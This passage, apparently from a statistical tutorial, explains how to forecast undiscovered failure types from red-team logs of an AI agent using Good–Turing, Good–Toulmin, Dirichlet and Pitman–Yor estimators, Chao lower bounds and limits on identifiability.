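Suppose that 909 of the 1,000 attempts in the running example actually passed, and that the judge wrongly flagged 1% of them. About nine of the 100 recorded failures would then be false. If these nine had nothing in common, the testers might give each its own type. In that case, only five of the 14 singletons would be real, and the estimated discovery probability should have been 0.5% instead of 1.4%. If the judge had instead repeatedly flagged one kind of harmless reply, the estimate would be less distorted, because the testers would probably group the false alarms into one type.

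Real judges can have error rates well above 1%. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) includes a human audit of an automated safety judge, which in one set of responses missed 2 of 177 unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 112 of 678 safe ones, or 17%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares language-model judges with 6,442 human-verified labels and finds that in adversarial tests they are on average only slightly better than a coin flip. Error rates also differ between target systems and attack methods, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, so a judge's accuracy in one campaign is a weak guide to its accuracy in another.

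The other cause is describing one failure in two ways. Li and colleagues had to merge "Theorem of Pythagoras" with "Pythagorean theorem", and two testers can easily write up the same weakness in different words. If someone mislabels one of the 20 failures in the most common type, that type's count drops to 19 and the log gains a singleton.

Automated matching can make this mistake too. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) used a language model to check whether reported flaws matched known vulnerabilities. Its results agreed with human experts' judgments on 48 of 50 findings. In the other two, the model rejected a genuine match. In a red-team log, each such error could add a failure type that doesn't exist. Comparing repeated scans, or lists from separate teams, depends on the same kind of matching.

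Biologists have this problem with DNA sequencing, where a misread sequence can look like a new species. Chiu and Chao (2016), in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, predict how many singletons there should be from the numbers of types seen two, three and four times, which they assume to be reliable:

$$\hat f_1=\frac{2f_2^2}{3f_3}+2f_2\left(\frac{f_2}{3f_3}-\frac{f_3}{4f_4}\right).$$

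For viral DNA from pig faeces, this reduced the number of singletons from 8,025 to 2,831 and the estimated total number of types from 62,057 to 10,261. In simulations with a 10% error rate, the number of singletons kept rising as the sample grew, whereas without errors it eventually fell.

For the running example, the formula predicts 11.5 singletons, compared with the 14 observed. This is only weak evidence that two or three of the observed singletons are false, because the prediction depends on very few types. If one of the two types seen four times had been seen five times, the prediction would drop to 7. *A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding data* reports that the method can give negative values when data are sparse.

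Deleting every singleton is simpler, but it would reduce the estimated discovery probability to zero. Biologists disagree about whether to delete singletons. According to *Key features and guidelines for the application of microbial alpha diversity metrics*, the tools DADA2 and Deblur differ: DADA2 removes singletons and Deblur keeps them, so the estimated number of species depends partly on the software. *Divergence thresholds and divergent biodiversity estimates* describes a zooplankton study in which keeping singletons created extra types for species already identified, but also revealed a few species the analysis would otherwise have missed.

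There are only 14 singletons, so testers can reread their transcripts. They should also check a random sample of the passes, because the recorded failures don't include any that the judge missed.

### Similarity without fixed types

Some failures don't fit into separate types under any rule. Failure A may closely resemble B, and B may resemble C, while A and C have little in common. Any division then either separates similar failures or groups dissimilar ones. Two papers from November 2026 show that some estimates can be made without dividing failures into types.

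*A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (Feldman, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analyses a method that removes one observation at a time and checks whether it resembles any of the others. The fraction that resemble none estimates the probability that the next observation will be unlike everything seen so far. If we treat all passes in a red-team log as alike, and failures as alike when they have the same type, this fraction is again the number of singletons divided by the number of attempts, which is the Good–Turing estimator. Feldman and colleagues prove that the method's mean squared error shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of observations, whatever the similarity rule.

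In *Good–Turing for neighborhoods*, Yi (2026) settles an open question about the probability that the next observation resembles something seen exactly $k$ times. Yi proves that the mean squared error in estimating this probability is at most $53k/(2n)$, even if an observation can resemble several others at once. If testers record every failed transcript as a distinct item, the case $k=1$ gives the chance that the next attempt nearly repeats a known failure.

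This guarantee is loose for a campaign of ordinary size. With $k=1$ and 1,000 attempts, Yi's most precise version of the bound allows a typical error of about 15 percentage points. The actual error may be far smaller, but a forecaster can't use the theorem to distinguish a 1% chance from a 5% chance.

Both results assume that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, which is doubtful if testers build on their earlier successes. They also assume that the similarity rule was fixed in advance, so the guarantee no longer holds if testers look at the log and adjust the rule until the groups seem sensible. Feldman and colleagues study a related problem, in which an analyst uses a sample to select a region of outcomes and then estimates the unseen part of that region from the same sample. They show that the estimate can be inaccurate, but prove that it is reliable if the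 possible regions form a simple enough family. Testers can avoid using the same data twice by choosing their similarity rule on the log of an earlier campaign.

### Several failures in one attempt

Each failed attempt in the running example has one type, but a long agent run might leak a file, invent a fact and delete a message. Testers looking for one of these failures can easily overlook the others. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) reports a human review of 25 answers that avoided the false claim the researchers were tracking but were still flagged by automated judges. The reviewers found a different error in 22 of these apparent false alarms.

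For data of this kind, Böhme uses a table with a row for each type and a column for each input, marking which types each input showed. Every type has its own probability of appearing, and these probabilities can add up to more than 1. A singleton is a type that appears in exactly one attempt, regardless of what else happened in that attempt. Li and colleagues instead split each response into its items and count every item as a separate observation. Treating these items as independent draws is less convincing, because a language model that lists 20 theorems will usually avoid repeating itself.

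When an attempt can reveal several types, the discovery probability need not equal the expected number of new types in the next attempt. Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2019), in *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models*, estimate the expected number with a formula of the same form as the Good–Turing estimator. Suppose the 14 singletons in the running example had come from only seven attempts, two in each. The expected number of new types would still be about 0.014, but the estimated chance of any discovery would be 0.7%, because only seven of the 1,000 attempts showed a type that no other attempt did.

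The choice of divisor also matters. Böhme's estimate for inputs with several types divides the number of singletons by the total number of sightings, in a setting where every input shows at least one type. Most red-team attempts show none. With the 100 sightings in the running example, this formula gives 14%, which estimates the chance that the next failure is of a new type. The estimated chance that the next attempt reveals a new type is still 1.4%.

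## Computing the predictive distribution of new failure types

In the running example, the estimated chance that the next failure is of a new type is 14%. The expected number of new types among the next 100 failures is less than 14, because each discovery leaves less probability for the types still unseen. A forecast for a block of attempts has to allow for this decline. It should also give a whole distribution, since a developer hiring people to repair failures needs to plan for more than the average outcome.

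It is easiest to forecast the next 100 failed attempts first and account for the passes afterwards. The log already contains 100 failures, so the horizon is 1.

### Estimates that need no prior

*Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces the Good–Turing estimator to a 1953 paper by the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked on the problem with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime code-breaking centre. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, by Lee and Böhme, gives a short derivation. A type with probability $p_i$ is still unseen after $n$ attempts with probability $(1-p_i)^n$, so the expected discovery probability is $\sum p_i(1-p_i)^n$. This sum equals the expected number of singletons in $n+1$ attempts, divided by $n+1$. Good–Turing estimates it as the number of singletons actually seen in $n$ attempts, divided by $n$, which gives the earlier figures of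 14% per failed attempt and 1.4% per attempt.

The Good–Turing estimate is nearly unbiased but can be imprecise. For 1,000 attempts and 95% confidence, a guarantee in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) allows an error of 16 percentage points, about as loose as Yi's bound. Lee and Böhme used a genetic algorithm to search for better formulas, but the ones it found typically had only about 20% less mean squared error than Good–Turing.

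To forecast a block of attempts, Good and Toulmin, in *The Number of New Species, and the Increase in Population Coverage*, extended the same idea. Let $t$ be the horizon, so that the forecast covers $tn$ further attempts. If the count of each type follows a Poisson distribution, a type is missing from the first $n$ attempts but appears in the next $tn$ with probability

$$e^{-np_i}\left(1-e^{-tnp_i}\right)=e^{-np_i}\left(tnp_i-\frac{(tnp_i)^2}{2!}+\frac{(tnp_i)^3}{3!}-\cdots\right).$$

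The probability of seeing the type exactly $r$ times in the first $n$ attempts is $e^{-np_i}(np_i)^r/r!$. Each term in the series is therefore $t^r$ times one of these probabilities, with alternating signs. Summing over all types and substituting the observed counts gives the Good–Toulmin estimate of the number of new types:

$$t f_1-t^2 f_2+t^3 f_3-t^4 f_4+\cdots$$

Here $f_r$ is the number of types seen exactly $r$ times. For the next 100 failures $t=1$, and the estimate is

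$$14-6+3-2-1-1-1+1-1=6.$$

The last five terms come from the five most common types, which the testers saw 6, 8, 10, 13 and 20 times. Each even count subtracts 1 and each odd count adds 1. If the most common type had appeared 19 times instead of 20, the forecast would have been 8, but a type seen about 20 times provides almost no information about the unseen ones. Its contribution would average out over many campaigns but is noise in a single one. Since each of the 30 types contributes plus or minus 1, the estimate has a standard error of up to about $\sqrt{30}$, or 5.5. If nine of the singletons were false alarms, as in the earlier example of an imperfect judge, the formula would forecast minus 3 new types.

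Statisticians reduce this noise by shrinking the later terms. The best-known application is to Shakespeare's vocabulary. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) recounts that Efron and Thisted treated Shakespeare's known works as a sample of words and concluded that the models were consistent with at least 35,000 more. To smooth the formula, the forecaster picks a cut-off $L$ and multiplies the $r$th term by the probability of at least $r$ heads in $L$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $1/(1+t)$. This hardly changes the first term and removes all terms beyond the $L$th. For the running example, the smoothed forecast is 9.7 new types with $L=6$ and 8.8 with $L=10$. The plain formula therefore seems to give 6 largely because the most common types were each seen an even number of times.

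These estimates assume nothing about how the type probabilities are spread, but each gives only a single number. *Gaussian credible intervals in Bayesian nonparametric estimation of the unseen* (Contardi, Dolera and Favaro, 2025) describes measuring the uncertainty of such estimates as still an open problem, especially at horizons above 1. A Bayesian model gives a distribution, but it requires a prior.

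### Rules for repeats and discoveries

A species sampling model is an exchangeable sequence in which each new item either repeats a known type or starts a new one, with probabilities that depend only on how often each type has appeared. *Defining Predictive Probability Functions for Species Sampling Models* (Lee, Quintana and colleagues, 2013) describes a 1996 result by Jim Pitman that extends de Finetti's theorem to these sequences. Any such sequence behaves as if someone first drew a random list of type probabilities and then drew items independently from that list. Some probability may be left over for types that never recur.

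Some plausible prediction rules aren't exchangeable. To make common failures much more likely to recur, a forecaster might give each known type a weight equal to the square of its count and a new type a weight of 1. After one failure of type A, the record "new type B, then A" has probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, while "A, then new type B" has probability 1/2 × 1/5 = 1/10. The rule isn't exchangeable because these records contain the same failures in a different order but have different probabilities. If the weights equal the counts themselves, both records have probability 1/6. Lee and colleagues prove that, if each known type's weight depends only on its own count and the weight of a new type is constant, the rule is exchangeable only if the known types' weights are proportional to their counts.

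That rule is the predictive rule of the Dirichlet process. After $n$ failures, of which $n_j$ were of type $j$, the next failure is

- of a new type with probability $\dfrac{\theta}{\theta+n}$,
- of known type $j$ with probability $\dfrac{n_j}{\theta+n}$.

Here $\theta$ is the weight of all failure types not yet seen, no longer a failure rate. It is a positive number in the same units as the failure counts, so with $\theta=10$ the forecaster treats the unseen types as if they had a combined count of 10.

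The Pitman–Yor process adds a second number $\sigma$, called the discount, which is at least 0 and less than 1. If the log contains $k$ types so far, the next failure is

- of a new type with probability $\dfrac{\theta+\sigma k}{\theta+n}$,
- of known type $j$ with probability $\dfrac{n_j-\sigma}{\theta+n}$.

The rule subtracts $\sigma$ from the count of each known type and adds the total to the weight of new types. It reduces to the Dirichlet process when $\sigma=0$, and it allows negative $\theta$ when $\sigma>0$, as long as $\theta$ exceeds $-\sigma$.

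*Bayesian Nonparametric Inference for "Species-sampling" Problems* (Balocchi, Favaro and Naulet, 2022) describes an urn that produces these probabilities when $\theta$ is positive. The urn begins with one black ball of weight $\theta$, and the chance of drawing any ball is proportional to its weight. A coloured ball, when drawn, goes back with a new ball of the same colour and weight 1. Drawing the black ball represents discovering a new type. The black ball then goes back with its weight increased by $\sigma$, along with a ball of a new colour and weight $1-\sigma$. Under the Dirichlet process the black ball never gets heavier, so discoveries become rarer at a fixed pace. Under Pitman–Yor, each discovery makes further discoveries more probable than they would otherwise have been.

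This difference determines how the number of types grows. Under the Dirichlet process it grows like $\theta\log n$, so each doubling of a long campaign adds about the same number of types, which is about 10 when $\theta=14.2$. Under Pitman–Yor with $\sigma>0$, the number grows like $n^\sigma$, so each doubling eventually multiplies it by $2^\sigma$, an increase of about 15% if $\sigma=0.2$ and 32% if $\sigma=0.4$. A power law describes a system with a long tail of failure types, each rare but together numerous enough that testers keep finding new ones.

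A forecaster can also choose between the Dirichlet process and Pitman–Yor by deciding what should affect the chance that the next failure is a new type. Balocchi and colleagues report that the Dirichlet process is the only species sampling model in which this chance depends on the number of observations alone. For a fixed $\theta$, the chance is the same whether the first 100 failures included two types or 90. Few red-teamers would accept that, so they need either to estimate $\theta$ from the log or to use Pitman–Yor, in which the number of types found directly affects the chance.

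### Fitting the two numbers

The usual way to choose $\theta$ and $\sigma$ is to find the values that make the log most probable. The probability of the whole log is the product of the rule's predictions for each failure in turn. For Pitman–Yor, this product is

$$\frac{(\theta+\sigma)(\theta+2\sigma)\cdots(\theta+(k-1)\sigma)}{(\theta+1)(\theta+2)\cdots(\theta+n-1)}\;\prod_{j=1}^{k}(1-\sigma)(2-\sigma)\cdots(n_j-1-\sigma).$$

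The first numerator comes from the discoveries and the second product from the repeats, so a singleton contributes nothing to the second product. Because the model is exchangeable, the forecaster needs only the counts, not the order of the failures.

For the Dirichlet process, the best $\theta$ is the one under which the expected number of types in $n$ failures equals the number found:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\theta}{\theta+i-1}=k.$$

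With $n=100$ and $k=30$, the solution is $\theta=14.2$. For Pitman–Yor, a numerical search gives approximately $\sigma=0.2$ and $\theta=9.3$.

The best Pitman–Yor setting found in the search fits the log only slightly better than some alternatives. The log is 79% as probable under the fitted Dirichlet process as under that setting, and 63% as probable under $\sigma=0.4$ and $\theta=4.5$, which imply a much heavier tail. A hundred failures are too few to tell which of these growth patterns the system follows.

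Balocchi and colleagues prove that, if the type probabilities have a power-law tail, the estimate of $\sigma$ converges to the right value as the sample grows. The estimate of $\theta$ does not become reliable, because the likelihood stays nearly flat in $\theta$ however large the sample. They therefore advise caution with any posterior for $\theta$, which will depend heavily on its prior. In a long campaign, uncertainty about $\theta$ may have little effect on the forecast, since $\theta$ becomes a small part of $\theta+\sigma k$ as $k$ grows. In the running example, however, $\theta$ is 9.3 and $\sigma k$ is only 6.

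### From the rule to a distribution

Lijoi, Mena and Prünster (2007), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Estimation of the Probability of Discovering New Species*, used exchangeability and random species proportions to forecast how many new species a further sample would contain. Contardi and colleagues credit them with the first such analysis under the Pitman–Yor prior. They also give a formula, from later work, for the expected number of new types in $m$ further failures:

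$$\left(k+\frac{\theta}{\sigma}\right)\left[\frac{(\theta+n+\sigma)_m}{(\theta+n)_m}-1\right].$$

The subscript denotes a rising factorial, $(x)_m=x(x+1)\cdots(x+m-1)$. For $m=1$ the formula reduces to $(\theta+\sigma k)/(\theta+n)$, as it should. With $\sigma=0.2$ and $\theta=9.3$, the first factor is 30 + 46.5 = 76.5. The ratio of rising factorials for $m=100$ is 1.139, so the forecast is 76.5 × (1.139 − 1), or 10.6 new types. When $\sigma=0$ the formula would divide by zero, so the expected number is instead the sum of the $m$ discovery probabilities $\theta/(\theta+n)$, $\theta/(\theta+n+1)$ and so on. With $\theta=14.2$, this sum is 9.0.

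An exact formula for the whole distribution exists, but it becomes very slow to compute for large $m$. Simulation is simpler. Contardi and colleagues set out the procedure, which for the running example works as follows:

1. Start with $n=100$ failures and $k=30$ types. The next failure is new with probability (9.3 + 0.2 × 30)/109.3, or 14.0%. Draw a random number to decide whether it is.
2. If it is new, raise $k$ to 31. Either way, raise $n$ to 101 and recalculate. The next probability is 14.1% after a discovery and 13.9% after a repeat.
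3. Continue until there are 100 simulated failures, and record how many were new.
4. Repeat the whole procedure several thousand times.

The recorded totals are a sample from the predictive distribution. Their average approximates the 10.6 above, and a range that contains 95% of them is a 95% predictive interval. The simulation does not need to track which known type each repeat belongs to, because only $n$ and $k$ affect later discoveries.

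For large campaigns, Contardi and colleagues replace the simulation with a normal distribution whose mean and variance they calculate directly. In one test, a sample of 977 observations contained 300 species, and the model forecast 156 new ones in a second sample of the same size. The simulated 95% interval was 130 to 184, and the normal approximation gave 129 to 183. The approximation also works reasonably well for the much smaller running example, giving about 4.2 to 17.0, compared with 5 to 17 from the model's own distribution.

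### From failed attempts to attempts

Testers can plan the number of attempts but not the number of failures. If the forecaster starts with a uniform prior on the failure rate, the 100 failures already seen lead to a forecast of about 101 more in the next 1,000 attempts, with a 95% interval from roughly 75 to 128.

To account for this, the forecaster begins each simulation by drawing a failure rate from its parameter posterior and using that rate to draw the number of failures in 1,000 attempts. It then simulates the types of that many failures. Fortini and Petrone describe this averaging over unknown quantities for predictive distributions in general. The procedure assumes that the failure rate carries no information about how varied the failures are.

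Modeling how often the system fails separately from how many different ways it fails lets each have its own prior. If the 900 passes were entered into the model as one very large type, the same two parameters, $\theta$ and $\sigma$, would govern both.

The following table compares the methods. Each range covers at least 95% of the predictive distribution.

| Method | Chance that the next failure is new | Expected new types in next 100 failures | Range for next 100 failures | Range for next 1,000 attempts |
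|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good–Turing, Good–Toulmin | 14.0% | 6 | none | none |
| Smoothed Good–Toulmin | none | 9 to 10 | none | none |
| Dirichlet, θ = 14.2 | 12.4% | 9.0 | 4 to 15 | 4 to 15 |
| Pitman–Yor, σ = 0.2, θ = 9.3 | 14.0% | 10.6 | 5 to 17 | 5 to 18 |
| Pitman–Yor, σ = 0.4, θ = 4.5 | 15.8% | 12.7 | 6 to 20 | 6 to 21 |

Uncertainty about the number of failures widens the ranges very little. By the end of the second 1,000 attempts, about 7% to 11% of failures are of new types, so 25 extra failures would add only two or three new types.

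### Why the forecasts differ

The three Bayesian forecasts start fairly close together, with discovery probabilities between 12.4% and 15.8%. They diverge because these probabilities fall at different rates. After 100 more failures, the Dirichlet probability is 6.6%, whatever the testers have found. Under the heavier-tailed Pitman–Yor setting, it is still 10.6% on average, because each new type adds 0.4 to the weight given to undiscovered types.

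All three settings fit the log about equally well, so choosing one and reporting only its range would understate the uncertainty. A forecaster can instead put a prior on the settings. With equal prior weights, the posterior weights are about 33% for the Dirichlet process, 41% for $\sigma=0.2$ and 26% for $\sigma=0.4$. The combined forecast for the next 1,000 attempts is about 11 new types, with a range of 4 to 18. A prior on only three settings is crude, and a fuller analysis would use a continuous one.

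The Bayesian and non-Bayesian methods also use different parts of the log. Good–Turing uses only the number of singletons. Under Pitman–Yor with given $\theta$ and $\sigma$, the forecast depends only on $n$ and $k$, so singletons affect it only through the fitted values of $\theta$ and $\sigma$. If another log also had 100 failures and 30 types, but every type appeared three or four times, common sense and Good–Turing would both suggest that the testers had found nearly every type. The fitted Dirichlet process would still forecast 9 new types, because $n$ and $k$ are unchanged.

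This happens because both priors assume an unlimited supply of types with widely varying probabilities. Contardi and colleagues include a test that shows the effect, using data they describe as 2,000 draws from a uniform distribution on the whole numbers from 0 to 500. The sample contained 447 distinct values, so at most 54 remained unseen, but the model forecast 116 new ones in the next 2,000 draws, with a 95% interval of 96 to 137. The paper calls this interval "exact" because it follows exactly from the model. The test was meant to check whether the normal approximation reproduced the interval. It did so perfectly, but both intervals lie entirely above the maximum possible value of 54.

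This problem doesn't arise in the running example. The fitted Dirichlet process predicts about 12.5 singletons and 5.5 types seen twice, and the log has 14 and 6.

### Attempts that reveal several types

All the Bayesian forecasts so far assume that each failed attempt has exactly one type. When an attempt can reveal several types, the number of singletons divided by the number of attempts estimates the expected number of new types in the next attempt rather than the probability of finding a new type.

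Ayed and colleagues analyse this estimate under a model in which each type appears in an attempt with its own probability, independently of the others. Let $W$ be an upper limit on the expected number of types per attempt. They prove that the mean squared error is at most

$$\frac{W^2}{n^2}+\frac{2n+1}{n(n+1)}\,W.$$

Estimation gets harder as $W$ grows because a system that shows many types per attempt is like several separate systems, each with its own unseen part to estimate. The running example has 100 sightings in 1,000 attempts, so $W$ is probably about 0.1. The upper bound on the typical error is then 0.014 new types per attempt, which is as large as the estimate.

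A Bayesian version replaces the Pitman–Yor process with a beta process, which is a prior for a long list of separate probabilities. In the form that Ayed and colleagues use, it has a parameter like $\sigma$ that controls the tail. If the forecaster estimates the overall scale from the singletons, the prediction for the next attempt is once more 14/1,000. For later attempts, the expected number of new types falls roughly in proportion to $n^{\sigma-1}$. The total for a horizon of $t$ is therefore approximately

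$$f_1\,\frac{(1+t)^\sigma-1}{\sigma}.$$

For the next 1,000 attempts, this gives an expected 10.4 new types with $\sigma=0.2$ and 11.2 with $\sigma=0.4$. With the parameters fixed, the number of new types follows a Poisson distribution, so the 95% range for $\sigma=0.2$ is 5 to 17. There is no need to forecast the number of failures separately, because a pass is an attempt that shows no failure types.

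The range assumes that types appear independently. If one kind of attack usually triggers three related failures, new types will arrive in groups, and the true range will be wider. In 2022, Balocchi and colleagues described Bayesian nonparametric methods for this kind of data as still mostly unexplored, so testers who use these methods have less experience to draw on than those who use the Pitman–Yor process.

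### KnowSum: the same method applied to language models

Li and colleagues applied these estimates on a large scale in a study that asked language models to list theorems and diseases. Their method, KnowSum, follows the same stages as a red-team forecast. They check the answers, merge duplicates, and count how many items appeared once, twice and so on. They then enter these counts in the smoothed Good–Toulmin formula, which they call the smoothed Good–Turing estimator.

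For theorems, they sent each of nine models the same prompt 30,000 times, asking for 20 theorems each time, and checked the answers against Wikipedia and two mathematical databases. For diseases, they used 3,000 prompts that asked for 50 diseases each and checked the answers against a medical catalogue. They then forecast how many new items would appear at a horizon of 100 and added this forecast to the number of items already seen to estimate the total.

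Allowing for unseen theorems reversed the models' ranking. The older ChatGPT-3.5-turbo named 868 distinct theorems and ChatGPT-4o named 702, but the estimated totals were 1,064 and 1,189 respectively, because ChatGPT-4o's answers included a larger proportion of rare theorems. A red team could likewise rank two systems wrongly if it compared only the number of failure types found so far.

To test the forecasts, the researchers shuffled the responses, treated a half, a third or a quarter of them as the observed sample, and forecast how many new theorems the rest would contain. Over 100 random shuffles, the average forecasts were close to the true numbers for all the models tested. This is good evidence for the method at horizons of 1, 2 and 3, but much weaker evidence for the published totals, which use a horizon of 100. Shuffling also makes the observed and remaining responses alike on average,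 so the test could not reveal a problem caused by the order of the queries.

At a horizon of 100, the forecast depends strongly on the cut-off $L$. Each singleton adds 5.8 unseen items to the forecast if $L=6$, but 9.5 if $L=10$. The researchers used the held-back data to choose among cut-offs of 6, 8 and 10, but this data again covers only the short horizons.

Their other results may partly reflect this dependence. In one experiment, they asked each model 1,000 times to describe a possible use of language models, and in another to invent a dream job. For most models, the items seen made up about 23% of the estimated total in both experiments. The researchers suggest that models commonly produce only a modest part of what they could. But when most items are singletons, the cut-off may largely determine this percentage, whichever model produced the answers.

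Clearer instructions, more answers per query and a higher temperature also increased both the number of theorems seen and the estimated total. Each estimate therefore applies only to the prompt and settings used to produce it. Similarly, a forecast from a red-team log covers only further attempts of the kind the testers have already made.

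## How far ahead the forecast can reach

Over the next 100 failures, the three Bayesian forecasts for the running example differ by fewer than four types. Suppose the developer asks instead about the next 10,000 failures, which is a horizon of 100 and would take about 100,000 attempts at the observed failure rate. Assume that exchangeability holds throughout, so the system stays the same and later attempts are of the same kind as earlier ones. The same predictive formulas then give these expected numbers of new types:

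| Model | Next 100 failures | Next 1,000 | Next 10,000 | Approximate 95% range for next 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet, θ = 14.2 | 9 | 32 | 64 | 49 to 80 |
| Pitman–Yor, σ = 0.2, θ = 9.3 | 11 | 45 | 113 | 82 to 146 |
| Pitman–Yor, σ = 0.4, θ = 4.5 | 13 | 65 | 216 | 150 to 290 |

The largest forecast is 1.4 times the smallest at 100 failures and 3.4 times at 10,000. The top and bottom ranges in the last column are far apart, even though the log is only about 1.25 times as probable under the Dirichlet process as under the heavier-tailed Pitman–Yor setting.

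The models' forecasts diverge because they give different estimates of how many failure types are too rare to have affected the log. Each model extrapolates that number from the pattern among the common types. A type that accounts for one failure in 10,000 has a 99% chance of being absent from the first 100 failures and a 63% chance of appearing in the next 10,000. By the end of those 10,000 failures, the chance that the next failure is of a new type is 0.14% under the Dirichlet process and about 1% under the heavier-tailed setting.

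A simpler formula has the same weakness. For long horizons, Eriksson assumes a power-law tail and estimates its exponent as the number of singletons divided by the number of types found, here 14/30. With $k$ types found and a horizon of $t$, the forecast is $k\,[(1+t)^{14/30}-1]$, which gives 11 new types at a horizon of 1 and about 230 at a horizon of 100. The forecast of 230 is close to the 216 in the table, but their agreement is weak support for either number because both assume a power law.

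The same thing happens with real data. *Security Fix Dynamics* (2026) fits growth curves to weekly counts of security fixes in the Linux kernel during 2026. An exponential curve, a straight line and a curve that levels off all fit about equally well, but they predict discovery rates of about 25, 8 and 5 times the historical level by the end of 2027.

### Why the Good–Toulmin series breaks down

The Good–Toulmin formula needs no assumption about the tail, but it fails soon after a horizon of 1. Its $r$th term is $t^r f_r$ with alternating signs, so for the next 200 failures ($t=2$) the one type seen 20 times contributes $-2^{20}$, or about minus a million. The total forecast is −1,041,732 new types. Good and Toulmin called the unmodified estimate useless at such horizons and suggested a way of summing the series that seemed to work up to a horizon of about 4, but they could not bound its error.

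Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, attribute the problem to variance. If the counts follow Poisson distributions, the formula is unbiased at every horizon, and no other unbiased estimator exists. Stopping the series after a fixed number of terms reduces the variance but can create a large bias, because the last term dominates when most types have appeared about that many times. This bias usually changes sign with each extra term, so averaging over a random stopping point cancels much of it. The coin-toss weights in the smoothed formula do this averaging. With the cut-off that Orlitsky and colleagues recommend, $L=5$, the smoothed forecast for the next 200 failures is 15 new types. The three Bayesian models give 14, 18 and 22.

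They also prove how far ahead smoothing can predict. When error is measured as a fraction of $nt$, the largest possible number of new types, the mean squared error of the smoothed estimate is at most a constant times $n^{-1/t}$, whatever the type probabilities. No estimator can do better than $n^{-c/t}$ for some constant $c$, so the longest reliable horizon grows only in proportion to $\log n$. *Dualizing Le Cam's method for functional estimation* (2019) confirms this limit with sharper error rates.

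The horizon grows only logarithmically with the number of observations. Keeping $n^{-1/t}$ at 0.01 takes 100 observations for a horizon of 1, 10,000 for a horizon of 2, a million for a horizon of 3 and $10^{200}$ for a horizon of 100. Better smoothing reduces these numbers, but a horizon of 100 remains infeasible.

The theorem describes how the worst-case error scales, but it doesn't provide useful error bars for a particular campaign. An error of 10% of $nt$ would be 20 types over the next 200 failures, more than the forecast itself. For horizons up to 1, Eriksson derived a prediction interval for the Good–Toulmin estimate, which had been an open problem. The estimated variance is the forecast plus the sum of $t^{2r}f_r$. For the next 100 failures in the running example, this is 6 + 30 = 36, so the standard deviation is 6 and the 95% interval runs from 0 to about 18. The interval relies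 on a large-sample approximation and is wider than the Pitman–Yor range of 5 to 17, but it needs no prior.

Eriksson also tested longer horizons by simulation, with samples of about 1,000 observations. In one test, the $k$th most common of 10,000 species had a probability proportional to $1/k$. The smoothed estimator's 95% intervals contained the true number 77% of the time at a horizon of 2 and less than 1% of the time at a horizon of 5. A new estimator, whose weights Eriksson chose to minimise the worst-case error, had coverage of about 95% at both horizons, but this fell to 78% at a horizon of 5 when 5,000 species were all equally common. Horizons of 2 to 5 therefore seem within reach for a campaign with about 1,000 failures, ten times as many as in the running example.

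A forecast with a horizon of 100 is not reliable. With cut-offs of 6, 7 and 10, the smoothed formula gives forecasts of 23, 1 and about minus 400 new types in the next 10,000 failures. Li and colleagues extrapolated equally far for theorems, using up to 600,000 answers per model, but the natural logarithm of 600,000 is only about 13, far below 100.

### The total number of types

Testers can estimate a lower bound on the number of types still unfound. If a type's expected count in the log is $\lambda$, it is absent with probability $e^{-\lambda}$, appears once with probability $\lambda e^{-\lambda}$ and appears twice with probability $\lambda^2e^{-\lambda}/2$. Summing each of these over all types gives the expected values of $f_0$ (the number unfound), $f_1$ and $f_2$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then implies that

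$$E[f_0]\;\ge\;\frac{E[f_1]^2}{2\,E[f_2]}.$$

Substituting the observed counts gives the Chao estimate. For the running example it is $14^2/(2\times 6)$, or about 16 unfound types, for a total of at least 46. The bound is exact only if all types are equally common, which these clearly are not.

Mao and Lindsay (2007), in *Estimating the Number of Classes*, show that this bound is the first in a series, each higher than the last. The second also uses the types seen three and four times, and is about 20 for the running example. It is more fragile, and would have no valid value if one of the two types seen four times had been seen five times.

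The Chao estimate is uncertain. If nine of the 14 singletons were a judge's false alarms, it would fall from 16 to 2. Mao and Lindsay apply it to a cholera epidemic in an Indian village, where 55 households had recorded cases. They estimate that at least 32 more households were infected without a case, but a conservative 95% lower limit is about 14.

No comparable upper bound exists on the number of failure types. Suppose the email agent has another 1,000 failure types, each with a probability of 1 in 10 million per attempt. There is a 90% chance that none of them would appear in 1,000 attempts. The same is true of a million types with a probability of 1 in 10 billion each. The testers' log would therefore probably be the same with or without these extra types. I. J. Good concluded that one can usually estimate only a lower bound on the number of species, because there may well be a great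 many extremely rare ones. Mao and Lindsay prove a version of this. In their model, any method for setting upper limits that is valid whatever the type probabilities will often give an infinite limit.

The difficulty remains even if no type is extremely rare. Testers might hold six sessions and record how many sessions each type appeared in. *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* (Link, 2004) constructs two populations for an equivalent problem with animals and traps. In one, the probability of detection per session is spread evenly between about 1% and 76%. In the other, it takes only three values, roughly 16%, 45% and 69%. Every type in both populations therefore has at least a 5% chance of turning up in the six sessions. Both populations give exactly the same distribution for the recorded counts, but if the testers have found 100 types, the first implies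 about 22 unseen types and the second about 15.

Link (2003), in *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, gives another example in which two standard families of distributions fit almost equally well, but one implies 83 unseen animals for every 100 seen and the other implies 156. Link warns that even very large samples may not distinguish between reasonable models of this kind.

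A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the data determines it. The total is not identifiable in Link's setting. It is formally identifiable in Mao and Lindsay's Poisson model, but this helps little in practice, because adding a vast number of rare types changes the distribution of counts too little to detect.

An estimate of the total therefore needs an assumption that links the unseen members of a population to the seen ones. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) call this an identifying assumption in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*. They study populations recorded on several overlapping lists, such as civilian deaths in the Kosovo war. The data can't show whether the assumption is true, and models that fit the data identically can give arbitrarily different totals. They recommend publishing no estimate if the context doesn't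 justify an assumption.

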